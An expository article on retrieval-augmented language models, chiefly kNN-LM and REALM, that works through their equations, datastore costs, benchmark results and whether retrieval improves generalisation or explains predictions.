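# Retrieval-augmented language models: does external memory improve generalisation and make predictions easier to explain?

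## External memory and the two claims made for it

A retrieval-augmented language model searches a collection of stored text while it predicts, and uses what it finds. An ordinary language model uses only its input and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Two early examples shaped much of the later work. kNN-LM (2019) looks up passages that resemble the one it is continuing and checks which word followed each of them. REALM (2020) learns to fetch documents from Wikipedia. Researchers claimed that such models generalise better and that the retrieved text shows why a model gave its answer.

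### Next-token prediction and perplexity

Most language models process text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is likely to continue with "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator". To write text, the model picks a token, appends it and predicts again. REALM is trained on a variant of this task, filling in blanks anywhere in a sentence using the words on both sides.

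The standard score for next-token prediction is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct tokens. Lower is better. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693 and 2.079, which average 1.386, so the perplexity is 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens, including the correct one, at every step would also score 4. If retrieved text raises only the 0.125 probability, to 0.5, perplexity falls to 2. The less probable token contributed three quarters of the original loss, so retrieval that helps with a few rare names can shift the score for a whole text.

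Perplexities from different papers are often not comparable, because they depend on how each model splits text into tokens. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) compared RETRO, their retrieval model, with a baseline without retrieval. On WikiText-103, a standard benchmark of Wikipedia articles, the baseline had a perplexity of 22.96, while an earlier model of similar design had 18.65. They attributed the gap to differences in the input layer and in how words were split. The safe comparison is between a model with retrieval and the same model without it.

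### Weights, datastores and search

Training stores a good deal of knowledge in a language model's weights, which serve as its parametric memory. For example, BERT, a Google model from 2018, completes "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom" with "pound" without consulting an outside source. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) objected that it is hard to tell which facts such a network holds or where, and that adding more facts means training a larger network.

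External memory is text, or vectors computed from text, that is stored outside a model's weights and that the model consults while predicting. The collection it searches is called the datastore. The field's usual abbreviation, RAG, comes from the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which pointed out that people can read, check and edit a memory made of raw text. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers do not agree on whether the documents in a RAG system are external memory or part of the model's context. It seems simplest to say that the stored document is external memory and the copy pasted into the model's input is context.

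Finding the right entry requires a measure of similarity. Older search methods, such as the classic BM25 formula, match words. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, contrast word matching with dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that closeness between lists can indicate similarity between texts. Take a query at (1, 2) and two stored passages at (2, 2) and (3, 0). The squared distances are 1 and 8, and the inner products, another common score, are 6 and 3. The passage at (2, 2) is the better match on both measures because it has the smaller distance and the larger inner product. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which are longer (1,024 numbers in kNN-LM).

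Nearest-neighbour search returns the k stored vectors closest to the query. Comparing the query with every entry in a huge datastore would take too long, so practical systems use approximate search. One common method groups the vectors into clusters in advance, then searches only the clusters whose centres are nearest the query. Approximate search can miss a true neighbour, but it is fast. RETRO queries a datastore of two trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds.

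Embeddings do not always beat word matching. When Lewis and colleagues replaced RAG's learned retriever, the component that selects entries, with the word-matching method BM25, accuracy on Natural Questions (real queries typed into Google) fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, BM25 scored slightly higher, 75.1% to 74.5%. They guess that this is because FEVER's claims are mostly about named entities, which word matching handles well.

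*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced kNN-LM, offers a hypothesis about why a lookup could help a model that has already trained on the same text. Recognising that two contexts are alike may be easier than knowing what follows them. Any English speaker knows that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" call for the same next words, even a speaker who cannot name a single novel. If the hypothesis is right, a model could recognise similar contexts and get the next words from its datastore.

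### Three ways into a prediction

kNN-LM brings in retrieved material at the very end. It converts the neighbours into a probability distribution over the next token and takes a weighted average of that and the network's own distribution. The network never reads the neighbours. That makes the method easy to attach to a finished model, with no further training, but Borgeaud and colleagues see a cost: the model has little ability to reason about what it retrieved.

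REALM treats the retrieved document as a latent variable, something unobserved that the model must sum over. Nobody tells it which document is the right one, so it weighs several:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · p(z | x)

Here x is the input, y the output and z a document, and the sum runs over the documents with the highest retrieval probability. Suppose the retriever gives document A a probability of 0.7 and document B 0.3, and the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.9 given A and 0.1 given B. The answer's total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

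The remaining option is to give the network the passages as input, without specifying how it should use them. The simplest version pastes them in front of the question. But the computation needed for attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the input's length. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) therefore encodes each passage separately, together with the question, and combines the results only when generating the answer. RETRO feeds retrieved chunks into the network's middle layers and fetches new ones every 64 tokens. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, classify RETRO's design separately, as "intermediate fusion". In all three designs the network itself processes the retrieved text, which is the feature that matters most here.

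Assistants with a search function also mostly read passages as input, partly because developers have limited access to the model. According to *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (2024), developers who reach a model only through its provider's interface can usually change only its input, not its middle layers or output distribution.

These categories overlap. REALM also passes retrieved text through the network, joining each document to the input, running the network once per document and then summing the results. Asai and colleagues therefore classify it with the models that take retrieved text as input. RAG does much the same in two versions, one that assumes a single document behind the whole answer and one that allows a different document for every token. The practical difference is whether the retrieved items are combined by arithmetic, as in kNN-LM, REALM and RAG, which gives each item a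 number for its share, or inside the network, which produces no such number.

| System | What it retrieves | How often | How the material enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | Next tokens, found through similar contexts | Every token | Weighted average of probabilities |
| REALM | Passages | Once per input | Separate readings, then a sum |
| RAG | Passages | Once per input | Separate readings, then a sum |
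| RETRO | Passages and their continuations | Every 64 tokens | Attention in the middle layers |
| Atlas | Passages | Once per input | Separate encoding, joint reading |

Storing an entry for every token takes a lot of space. Borgeaud and colleagues put the kNN-LM datastore for Wikipedia's four billion tokens at 15 terabytes, and RETRO's index for the same tokens at 215 gigabytes.

### From caches to search assistants

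Storing recent words and averaging them into a prediction is older than neural language models. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, trace it to speech recognition, where Kuhn proposed a cache model in 1988. A word that has just occurred is likely to occur again. For example, "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's tiger page but 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. Their version stored the network's internal state at each recent position along with the word that came next. With 2,000 stored positions, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 48.7 to 40.8. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, stored every past state and used approximate search to handle the millions that resulted. kNN-LM then stored training text instead of recently read text. Retrieval for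 question answering developed separately, from DrQA in 2017, which coupled a search engine to a reading network, to REALM and RAG, which trained the retriever and model together. RETRO enlarged the datastore to trillions of tokens, and Atlas tested retrieval with few training examples. Others pasted search results into the prompt of an existing model, and Asai and colleagues note that by 2024 search products built on language models did this. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) instead describes a parametric add-on trained to make a model predict as it would after reading retrieved evidence, so that later predictions can skip the search.

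### What "generalises better" can mean

The generalisation claim has three readings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Khandelwal and colleagues use "generalization" to mean lower perplexity on unseen text. The claim is in their title, and they write that kNN-LM "memorizes training data while improving generalization". kNN-LM lowered perplexity on the WikiText-103 test articles from 18.65 to 16.12. When a model has a datastore, test text is unseen only if it is missing from both the datastore and the training set. RETRO reached a perplexity of 3.92 on the same benchmark with its full datastore, but Borgeaud and colleagues attribute this partly to overlapping text that their filters missed. A better check is their set of Wikipedia articles that editors added or heavily rewrote in September 2021, months after the team collected its data. RETRO also beat its baseline on these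 articles, at every model size.

Izacard and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean accuracy on a task for which the model gets few labelled examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). They asked whether "memorisation can be decoupled from generalisation", that is, whether a model can learn a new task quickly without storing many facts in its weights. With 64 examples, Atlas answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly, almost three points more than PaLM, a Google model with about fifty times as many parameters. REALM's question-answering results do not test generalisation in this sense, because Guu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 79,000 questions.

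The remaining sense of generalisation is handling new text without retraining. In their abstract, Khandelwal and colleagues describe "effective domain adaptation, by simply varying the nearest neighbor datastore". A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on a collection of books, and a datastore of other books from the collection lowered it to 20.47. Training on books from the collection gave 11.89, so the datastore closed about three fifths of the gap.

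Lewis and colleagues tested RAG on 82 leadership positions whose holders changed between 2016 and 2018, asking who held each one and using a Wikipedia index from either year. When the index and question were from the same year, RAG got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the 2018 index it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 index only 4% of the 2018 ones. Guu and colleagues had mixed results when they gave REALM a newer copy of Wikipedia. It correctly filled in Jennifer Lawrence's surname as the founder of a production company that had no page in the older copy, but it completed a sentence about the prime minister of the United Kingdom with "Thatcher" using either copy.

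### What the explanation claim says

The explanation claim is that the retrieved items show why a model produced an output. Guu and colleagues make this claim outright. They aim to capture knowledge in a "more modular and interpretable way", list interpretability among REALM's benefits, and argue that people need provenance, a record of which stored items the system retrieved, before they can trust an answer. Lewis and colleagues are more cautious, saying that readable memory gives their model "a form of interpretability". Borgeaud and colleagues see the benefit as being able to inspect and change the neighbours RETRO uses.

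The kNN-LM paper does not claim that retrieval makes predictions easier to explain. Khandelwal and colleagues mention interpretability once, as a motive behind earlier nearest-neighbour models in computer vision. They print retrieved contexts beside predictions to find out why their method lowers perplexity.

A list of retrieved items shows what the search found, but not whether those items caused the answer. RAG's results give evidence both ways. In the test with world leaders, changing the index removed most of the correct answers, so the model must have relied heavily on the retrieved text. Yet on Natural Questions, RAG was also right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, and others from the model's weights. The conditions for calling retrieved items an explanation need separate treatment.

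In one of Lewis and colleagues' examples, RAG used both sources in a single sentence while writing a quiz clue about Hemingway. As it began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the document that mentions the novel had a high weight, but after the title's first word the weights evened out across the documents. Given only "The Sun", the same generator completed the title without retrieval.

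## Memory of single next words: kNN-LM

kNN-LM adds a very large lookup table to a finished language model, the base model, without changing its weights. Each entry records one context and the one token that followed it. Khandelwal and colleagues used a base model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, whose design came from Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli.

### Building the datastore

Building the datastore takes one pass over a corpus. At each position, the base model turns the text so far into a vector. kNN-LM saves that vector as a key and the token that actually came next as its value. Write D for the corpus, cᵢ for the context before token wᵢ, and f for the function that turns a context into a vector. The keys K and values V are then

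(K, V) = {(f(cᵢ), wᵢ) : (cᵢ, wᵢ) ∈ D}

A word has one entry for each time it occurs. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, counted 67,141 entries for "song" in their Wikipedia datastore and six for "FreeBSD". WikiText-103 has 103 million training tokens, so its datastore has 103 million entries. Khandelwal and colleagues gave the model at least 1,536 tokens of preceding text for each entry, so a key can reflect much more than the current sentence.

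Each key contains 1,024 numbers, which at two bytes each take up about two kilobytes per token of text. He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, put the whole WikiText-103 datastore at 200 gigabytes. Newer models tend to have longer vectors, and Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, put the datastore for five billion tokens at 40 terabytes.

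Khandelwal and colleagues used FAISS, an open-source library, to search the keys. It compressed each key to 64 bytes and sorted the keys into 4,096 clusters, and each query checks only the nearest 32. Building the index took about two hours on a single processor. Searching it is the slow part, because the system does it for every token. On He and colleagues' hardware, the base model processed 3,847 tokens a second alone and 277 with the datastore.

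### From neighbours to a prediction

At prediction time, the base model turns the current context x into a query vector f(x), and the search returns the k = 1,024 entries with the nearest keys. Let dᵢ be the squared distance between the query and the key of neighbour i, and let vᵢ be the token stored with that key. The kNN distribution is

p_kNN(y | x) = Σ δ(vᵢ, y) exp(−dᵢ) / Σ exp(−dᵢ)

Both sums run over the retrieved neighbours, and δ(vᵢ, y) is 1 if neighbour i holds the token y and 0 otherwise. Each neighbour therefore adds weight to its own token, and the weight shrinks exponentially with the squared distance. Dividing by the total weight makes the probabilities sum to 1. This conversion is usually called a softmax over negative squared distances.

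Any token that none of the neighbours holds gets a probability of zero. That rules out using the kNN distribution alone, because a single correct token with zero probability makes the perplexity of the whole text infinite. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, report infinite perplexity for every version they tried without a base model. The remedy, which Khandelwal and colleagues took from the unbounded cache that Grave and colleagues described in 2017, is to average the two distributions:

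p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

Here p_LM is the base model's distribution and λ is the interpolation weight. Khandelwal and colleagues chose λ by trying values on validation text separate from the training and test text. The best value for WikiText-103 was 0.25.

Suppose three neighbours lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 and hold the tokens A, B and A. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which total 0.553. The two neighbours that hold A give it a kNN probability of about 0.755, which leaves 0.245 for B. If the base model gives A 0.10 and B 0.30, and λ is 0.25, the final probabilities are

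A: 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.10 ≈ 0.264

B: 0.25 × 0.245 + 0.75 × 0.30 ≈ 0.286

B remains more probable than A, although the neighbours favour A by about three to one. A would become more probable only if λ rose above 0.28. Perplexity can still improve without a change in the ranking. If A is the correct token, its log-probability rises by 0.97 nats (natural-log units), whereas if B is correct, its log-probability falls by only 0.05 nats.

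Because the weights shrink exponentially, modest differences in distance can decide the outcome. Many later versions divide each distance by a temperature, τ, before taking the exponential. In the example, τ = 10 would give A a probability of 0.668, close to the two thirds it would get if all three neighbours counted equally. Nishida and colleagues got their best results at τ = 10 with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method is still used as a research tool. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) applies the same equations, with a temperature, to GPT-2 XL to test whether a datastore helps a model handle grammar as well with rare words as with common ones.

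### Why a miss costs little

The averaging step limits the harm that a bad lookup can do. Since p_kNN is never negative, the final probability of the correct token is at least (1 − λ) p_LM. Taking negative logarithms gives

−ln p ≤ −ln p_LM − ln(1 − λ)

The left side is the loss on that token, and the first term on the right is the loss without retrieval. Retrieval can therefore add at most −ln(1 − λ) to the loss, which is 0.288 nats at λ = 0.25. This worst case occurs when the search misses the correct token, whose probability then drops to three quarters of what the base model gave it. Even if the search missed on every token of the WikiText-103 test set, perplexity would rise only from 18.65 to 24.87.

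Gains have no such fixed ceiling. Let r be the ratio of p_kNN to p_LM for the correct token. The token's log-probability changes by ln(1 − λ + λr), which is positive exactly when r is greater than 1. Suppose the base model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01 and the neighbours give it 0.90. With λ = 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.2325, a gain of 3.15 nats, enough to offset ten complete misses.

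A datastore can therefore lower perplexity while making most individual predictions slightly worse. He et al. observed this on the WikiText-103 validation text, where the kNN probability of the correct token was at least as high as the base model's for only 39% of tokens. Mixing lowered the probability of the correct token for the other 61%. At λ = 0.25, this can raise the average loss over the whole text by at most 0.18 nats per token, and the gains on the remaining tokens were larger.

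Knowing when to trust the datastore could lower perplexity considerably. Xu and colleagues calculated that perplexity would fall to 14.23 if a system always picked whichever distribution, the base model's or the datastore's, gave the correct token more probability. Perplexity was 19.17 with a fixed λ and 21.75 for the base model alone. No real system can make that choice perfectly, since it requires knowing the correct token in advance.

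The limit on losses comes from averaging probabilities, so it does not apply to models that read retrieved passages as input. A misleading passage can change such a model's entire distribution.

### The 2019 results

The best-known result is a fall in perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12, an average gain of 0.146 nats per token. Khandelwal and colleagues filled the datastore with only the base model's own training text. Eight neighbours per query were enough to beat the previous record, and results kept improving as the number rose to the maximum of 1,024.

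Khandelwal and colleagues then added the continuous cache of Grave and colleagues, which brought perplexity to 15.79. With the cache but no datastore, perplexity was 18.27. They suggest that the cache helped less than it had with older networks because a transformer can learn to copy recent words through attention.

| Base model trained on | Datastore | Tested on | Perplexity without datastore | Perplexity with datastore |
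|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | Books | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

The third row was the most surprising result at the time, because looking text up worked better than training on it. A model trained on all three billion tokens had a higher perplexity, 15.17. A datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat that model, and performance was still improving at three billion. Khandelwal and colleagues proposed that developers could train small models to represent contexts and use a large datastore for the rest.

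The comparison was narrower than that proposal. Both models had the same architecture, and the one trained on 30 times as much text was trained for only twice as many steps. A larger model or longer training might have made better use of the text.

A more recent comparison favours training. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with four sizes of GPT-2, already trained on a large collection of web pages, and either trained each one further on WikiText-103 or gave it that text as a datastore. Further training gave lower perplexity at every size. The smallest model reached 14.76 with training and 15.62 with a datastore, and the largest reached 10.16 and 11.30.

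However, further training on new text lowered average accuracy on nine classification tasks from 67.5% to 60.8%, while kNN-LM left it almost unchanged at 67.2%. This is an advantage of the datastore for someone who wants better predictions on one kind of text without harming the model's other abilities.

In the last row of the table, a datastore of books closed about three fifths of the gap to training on books. The best λ there was 0.65, so nearly two thirds of each prediction came from the neighbours. When the neighbours miss the correct word, the added loss also rises with λ, to 1.05 nats at this setting.

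Junxian He and colleagues later found a much larger effect with a model trained on news. Its perplexity on legal text fell from 106.25 to 12.32 when they added a datastore of 19 million tokens from the same legal collection. They did not train a comparison model on the legal text, so we can't tell how close the datastore came to matching the gain from such training.

### One lookup in detail

In a WikiText-103 test passage about the Natives, a New Zealand rugby team of the 1880s, the task is to predict the token after "Having made a significant impact on the". The correct token is "development". The base model gave it a probability of 0.124, while the retrieved neighbours gave it 0.998, almost all from a single entry.

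| Stored context | Next token | Share of the kNN distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Warbrick, as captain of the Natives, "had a lasting impact on the" | development | 0.998 |
| Glebe, a club in a new competition, "made a big impact on the" | district | 0.00012 |
| A sportsman, of whom some argue that "his impact on the" | game | 0.000034 |
| A series with anime and manga adaptations "has had a significant impact on the" | development | 0.00000092 |

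The last of these contexts shares the longest run of words with the test passage, "a significant impact on the", yet it gets almost no weight. The entry with the most weight is about the same man and team as the test passage. Its weight is about 8,300 times the next-highest, which corresponds to a gap of about 9 in squared distance. With λ = 0.25, the final probability of "development" is 0.34, a gain of about one nat. The formula determines exactly how much each entry contributed, but that may not make an entry an explanation of the prediction.

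Other examples in the paper involve different kinds of memory. For a sentence about Anzac Day, the search found a nearly identical passage in the training text, and the correct token had a probability of 0.025 under the base model and 0.995 under the kNN distribution. After "Bizet's", several stored contexts continued with "Carmen", and its probability was 0.167 under the base model and 0.624 under the kNN distribution. In a description of an ageing mushroom, many verbs were plausible and the kNN probability was spread widely, but the correct verb, "develops", was still more probable under the kNN distribution (0.031) than under the base model (0.007).

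Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that kNN-LM helps most with rare patterns, such as facts, names and near-duplicate sentences. They based this on reading cases where the retrieved neighbours gave much better predictions than the base model. These cases illustrate successful lookups, but they do not establish how much of the total gain comes from rare patterns.

Nishida and colleagues measured it and came to a different conclusion. They re-split WikiText-103 so that the test text contained more rare tokens, then compared the average probability given to correct tokens of different frequencies. For tokens with fewer than about 100,000 entries in the datastore, the neighbours gave the correct token a lower average probability than the base model did. "FreeBSD" got 0.029 from the neighbours and 0.320 from the base model, while "song" got 0.525 from the neighbours and 0.421 from the base model.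 The 1,024 neighbours usually did not include a token that had fewer than ten entries.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as rare. In the Warbrick example, the next word, "development", is ordinary, but the passage before it is unusual. Nishida and colleagues also found no special benefit for rare contexts, but they measured rarity using only the last one to five tokens. By that measure, "impact on the" is a common context, even after a paragraph about an obscure rugby tour.

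Average probabilities can also mislead, because perplexity depends on logarithms. Suppose the base model gives two rare tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001, while the neighbours give them 0 and 0.4. The neighbours have the lower average, 0.2 compared with 0.3, yet mixing them in at λ = 0.25 lowers the first token's log probability by 0.29 nats and raises the second's by 4.61. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that average probability and perplexity can give different results.

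However, their perplexity results agree with their averages. The datastore lowered perplexity by 25% on the usual test set but by only 9% on the new one, which had more rare tokens. The new test set also overlapped less with the training text, so rarity may not fully explain the difference. On balance, the evidence is against the idea that kNN-LM is mainly a memory for rare words, but it is consistent with large gains on familiar words in unusual passages.

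### The case that similarity is easier than prediction

The datastore improved the base model's results on WikiText-103 even though the model had already trained on every entry in it. Khandelwal and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because recognising similar contexts is easier than predicting what follows them. They base their argument on experiments, though others have since proposed different explanations.

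The choice of key affects how much the datastore helps. In each layer of a transformer, self-attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. Khandelwal and colleagues tried vectors from several points in the final layer as keys. Validation perplexity was 17.96 without a datastore, 17.07 with the final output as the key, and 16.06 with the vector that enters the feed-forward network. They suggest that self-attention contributes more to representing the context, while the feed-forward network contributes more to the prediction.

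Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a model they trained themselves, where perplexity was 19.17 with keys from before the feed-forward network and 20.73 with keys from after it. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because scaling mattered as much as position in the layer. In the original kNN-LM experiments, the best vector had been normalised, which puts its numbers on a standard scale. The same vector before normalisation gave a worse perplexity of 17.06.

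Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether kNN-LM needed a learned measure of similarity. An n-gram model predicts by counting which tokens followed the last few tokens wherever they appeared in a corpus. If kNN-LM were only matching phrases, mixing in an n-gram model should help about as much. Adding the n-gram model improved perplexity by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for kNN-LM.

That result depended on the amount of text. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, counted matches of any length in 360 billion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many as WikiText-103 contains. They first removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. Mixing in the counts lowered the perplexity of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 4.65 to 4.20. It also lowered the perplexity of GPT-Neo 2.7B, which was trained on the collection the counts came from, from 7.77 to 6.76.

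Exact matching can therefore help even a model that has trained on the text being searched. This does not show that learned similarity is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues got lower perplexities than an earlier kNN-LM with the same base models, but that kNN-LM searched at most 1.2 billion tokens. When the text searched is only the size of WikiText-103, learned similarity still does much better, as the original comparison showed.

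In the remaining experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the network could memorise the training text in its weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, normally discourages this. They trained a model without dropout until its training loss reached zero, meaning that it predicted every training token perfectly. On validation text it did badly, with a perplexity of 28.59. Mixing its predictions with the ordinary model's improved perplexity by just 0.1, compared with 1.9 from the datastore.

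Xu and colleagues repeated the test by removing dropout from a trained model and training it for 92 more passes over the data. Mixing its predictions with the original model's lowered perplexity from 21.750 to 21.732. They suggest that the overfitted model memorised some useful rare contexts, but its errors on other tokens were too large for averaging to correct.

Khandelwal and colleagues conjecture that memorising the text makes the network worse at representing which contexts are similar, whereas a datastore can hold every example without affecting those representations. The experiment shows convincingly that this kind of memorising is no substitute for the datastore, but leaves open whether weights trained differently could do the same job. The overfitted network learned one correct token for each context, while the kNN distribution combines the tokens that followed up to 1,024 similar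 contexts.

Cao and colleagues trained a network of 124 million parameters on that richer target. They produced the target distributions by running a kNN search for every context in the training text, leaving out the context's own entry so that the search could not return the answer. Half the training objective was ordinary next-token prediction. Mixing the network's predictions with those of the smallest GPT-2 lowered perplexity from 24.89 to 13.36, compared with 15.62 when a datastore was used instead. With the largest GPT-2, perplexity was 10.93 using the network and 11.30 using the datastore.

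The target distributions came from the largest GPT-2, which may have given the smaller models an extra advantage. But the kind of target clearly mattered, because a network of the same size trained only in the ordinary way on the text reached 15.95 when mixed with the smallest GPT-2. So weights can hold much of what makes the datastore useful, provided the network is trained on both what followed each context and what followed similar ones.

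This weakens the case for keeping an explicit memory at prediction time, but not the claim that similarity between contexts is valuable, since the training targets came from a similarity search. Wei and colleagues trained a comparable one-billion-parameter network that takes up about 4 gigabytes, replaces a 40-terabyte datastore, and produces its first token 5.6 times as fast as kNN-LM. However, the network doesn't return a list of neighbours, so it outputs a probability for "development" without showing a stored sentence about Warbrick.

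## Memory of documents: REALM

kNN-LM attaches a datastore to a finished model and trains neither the model nor the search. REALM trains both together. As *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes, it was among the first systems to build retrieval into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from unlabelled text. Its datastore holds about 13 million passages from the English Wikipedia of December 2018, each up to 288 tokens long. Without labels for the right passages, the retriever has to learn which ones help from whether the predictions improve.

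### Retrieving, then reading

REALM's sum over retrieved passages has two parts. The retriever supplies p(z | x) for each passage z, and an encoder that reads x together with z supplies p(y | z, x):

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · p(z | x)

In pre-training, x is a sentence with words blanked out and y is the missing words. In fine-tuning, when the model is later trained on a particular task, x is a question and y is its answer.

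The retriever consists of two networks with BERT's design. One turns the input into an embedding e(x), and the other turns a passage's title and body into an embedding d(z). The relevance score f is the inner product of the two, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

f(x, z) = e(x) · d(z)

p(z | x) = exp f(x, z) / Σ exp f(x, z′)

The sum in the second line runs over every passage z′ in the datastore. A passage's embedding does not depend on the question, so the system can compute all 13 million embeddings in advance. The drawback is that the retriever only compares two embeddings and never processes the question and passage together.

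The encoder, a separate transformer, reads the input and one passage together as a single sequence, so attention can relate any word of the question to any word of the passage. In pre-training, it fills each blank with a token from the whole vocabulary. When answering questions, it scores spans (runs of consecutive tokens in the passage) and adds up the contributions of those that match the answer. REALM can therefore only give answers that appear word for word in a passage it retrieved, whereas RAG generates its answers freely.

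Running the encoder on 13 million passages for every blank would be far too slow. Guu and colleagues therefore sum over only the passages with the highest retrieval probability, using eight candidates in pre-training and five when answering questions. The approximation is good if the other passages have probabilities near zero.

Ranking passages by probability is the same as ranking them by inner product, so a fast approximate search can find the top few. But each training step changes the passage network, which makes the stored embeddings slightly out of date. Guu and colleagues therefore ran a second job alongside training that re-embedded every passage with a recent copy of the weights and built a new index about every 500 steps. The outdated index only determines which passages the system retrieves, because the training job recomputes their probabilities with the current weights. For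 fine-tuning, they built the index once and trained only the question side of the retriever.

### What the retriever learns

Training adjusts the weights to increase log p(y | x), and the gradient (written ∇) gives the direction of the adjustment. Only p(z | x) depends on the retriever's weights, so for those weights

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) ∇p(z | x) / p(y | x)

Two substitutions simplify this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and by Bayes' rule p(z | y, x) = p(y | z, x) p(z | x) / p(y | x). The result is

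∇ log p(y | x) = Σ p(z | y, x) ∇ log p(z | x)

For a softmax, ∇ log p(z | x) equals ∇f(x, z) minus the average of ∇f over all passages, weighted by their probabilities. Putting that in and collecting terms gives

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ r(z) ∇f(x, z)

r(z) = p(z | y, x) − p(z | x) = [p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] p(z | x)

The multiplier r(z) is a passage's probability once the correct answer is known (its posterior) minus its probability beforehand (its prior). Training pushes a passage's score up when r(z) is positive and down when it is negative. r(z) is positive exactly when p(y | z, x) is greater than p(y | x), that is, when the passage makes the correct answer more probable than a passage chosen by the retriever does on average. The multipliers sum to zero, so upward pushes on some passages' scores are balanced by downward pushes on others.

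Suppose the retriever gives passage A a prior of 0.6 and passage B a prior of 0.4, and the encoder gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 with A and 0.8 with B. Then p(y | x) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, and

r(A) = (0.1 / 0.38 − 1) × 0.6 ≈ −0.44

r(B) = (0.8 / 0.38 − 1) × 0.4 ≈ +0.44

The posteriors are 0.16 for A and 0.84 for B, which are also their shares of the answer's total probability. If a training step added r(A) and r(B) to the two scores, B's prior would rise from 0.40 to 0.62, and the probability of the correct answer would rise from 0.38 to 0.53. Real training changes the scores indirectly, through weights that all passages share.

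Guu and colleagues point out that if one passage makes the correct answer certain and every other passage makes it impossible, REALM's gradient is the same as in ordinary supervised learning with that passage labelled as the right one.

However, r(z) depends only on whether a passage makes the correct answer more probable, not on whether it supports the answer. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) gives the example of a question about how many districts Alabama has. The answer is seven. A passage that calls Alabama one of seven states with a certain tax on food contains the right word but no evidence for the answer. If the encoder picks "seven" from that passage, the retriever's score for the passage can go up.

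The factor p(z | x) also slows learning about passages that the retriever currently scores low. With p(y | x) still at 0.38, a passage as useful as B but with a prior of 0.001 would have an r of only about 0.001. A passage outside the top few has no term in the sum, so its score can rise only through changes to the shared weights. This makes it hard for a poorly initialised retriever to improve.

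### Keeping the signal useful

An untrained retriever returns passages unrelated to the input, so the encoder learns to ignore them. The correct answer then has the same probability whichever passage the encoder reads, so r(z) is zero for every passage and the retriever stops improving. Guu and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. They avoided it by first training the retriever on Lee and colleagues' Inverse Cloze Task, which is to match a sentence with the passage it came from. For example, a sentence about animals that are slower than horses but can outlast predators belongs with a passage on zebras, even though the sentence never mentions zebras. Lee and colleagues removed the sentence from its passage in 90% of cases and left it there in the other 10% so that the retriever would also learn to match words.

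Sachan, Patwary and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this first step in *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering*. The top five passages contained the answer to only 3.9% of the questions in Natural Questions with plain BERT embeddings, and to 32.3% after training on the Inverse Cloze Task.

The choice of blanks also affects how much the retriever learns. It learns almost nothing from a blank like "of" in "the currency of the UK", which can be filled in without looking anything up. Guu and colleagues blanked out names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", a method they call salient span masking. Filling in these blanks more often requires knowing a fact. For example, when "Fermat" was blanked out of a sentence about prime numbers, BERT gave the correct word almost no probability, while REALM gave it a probability of 0.129.
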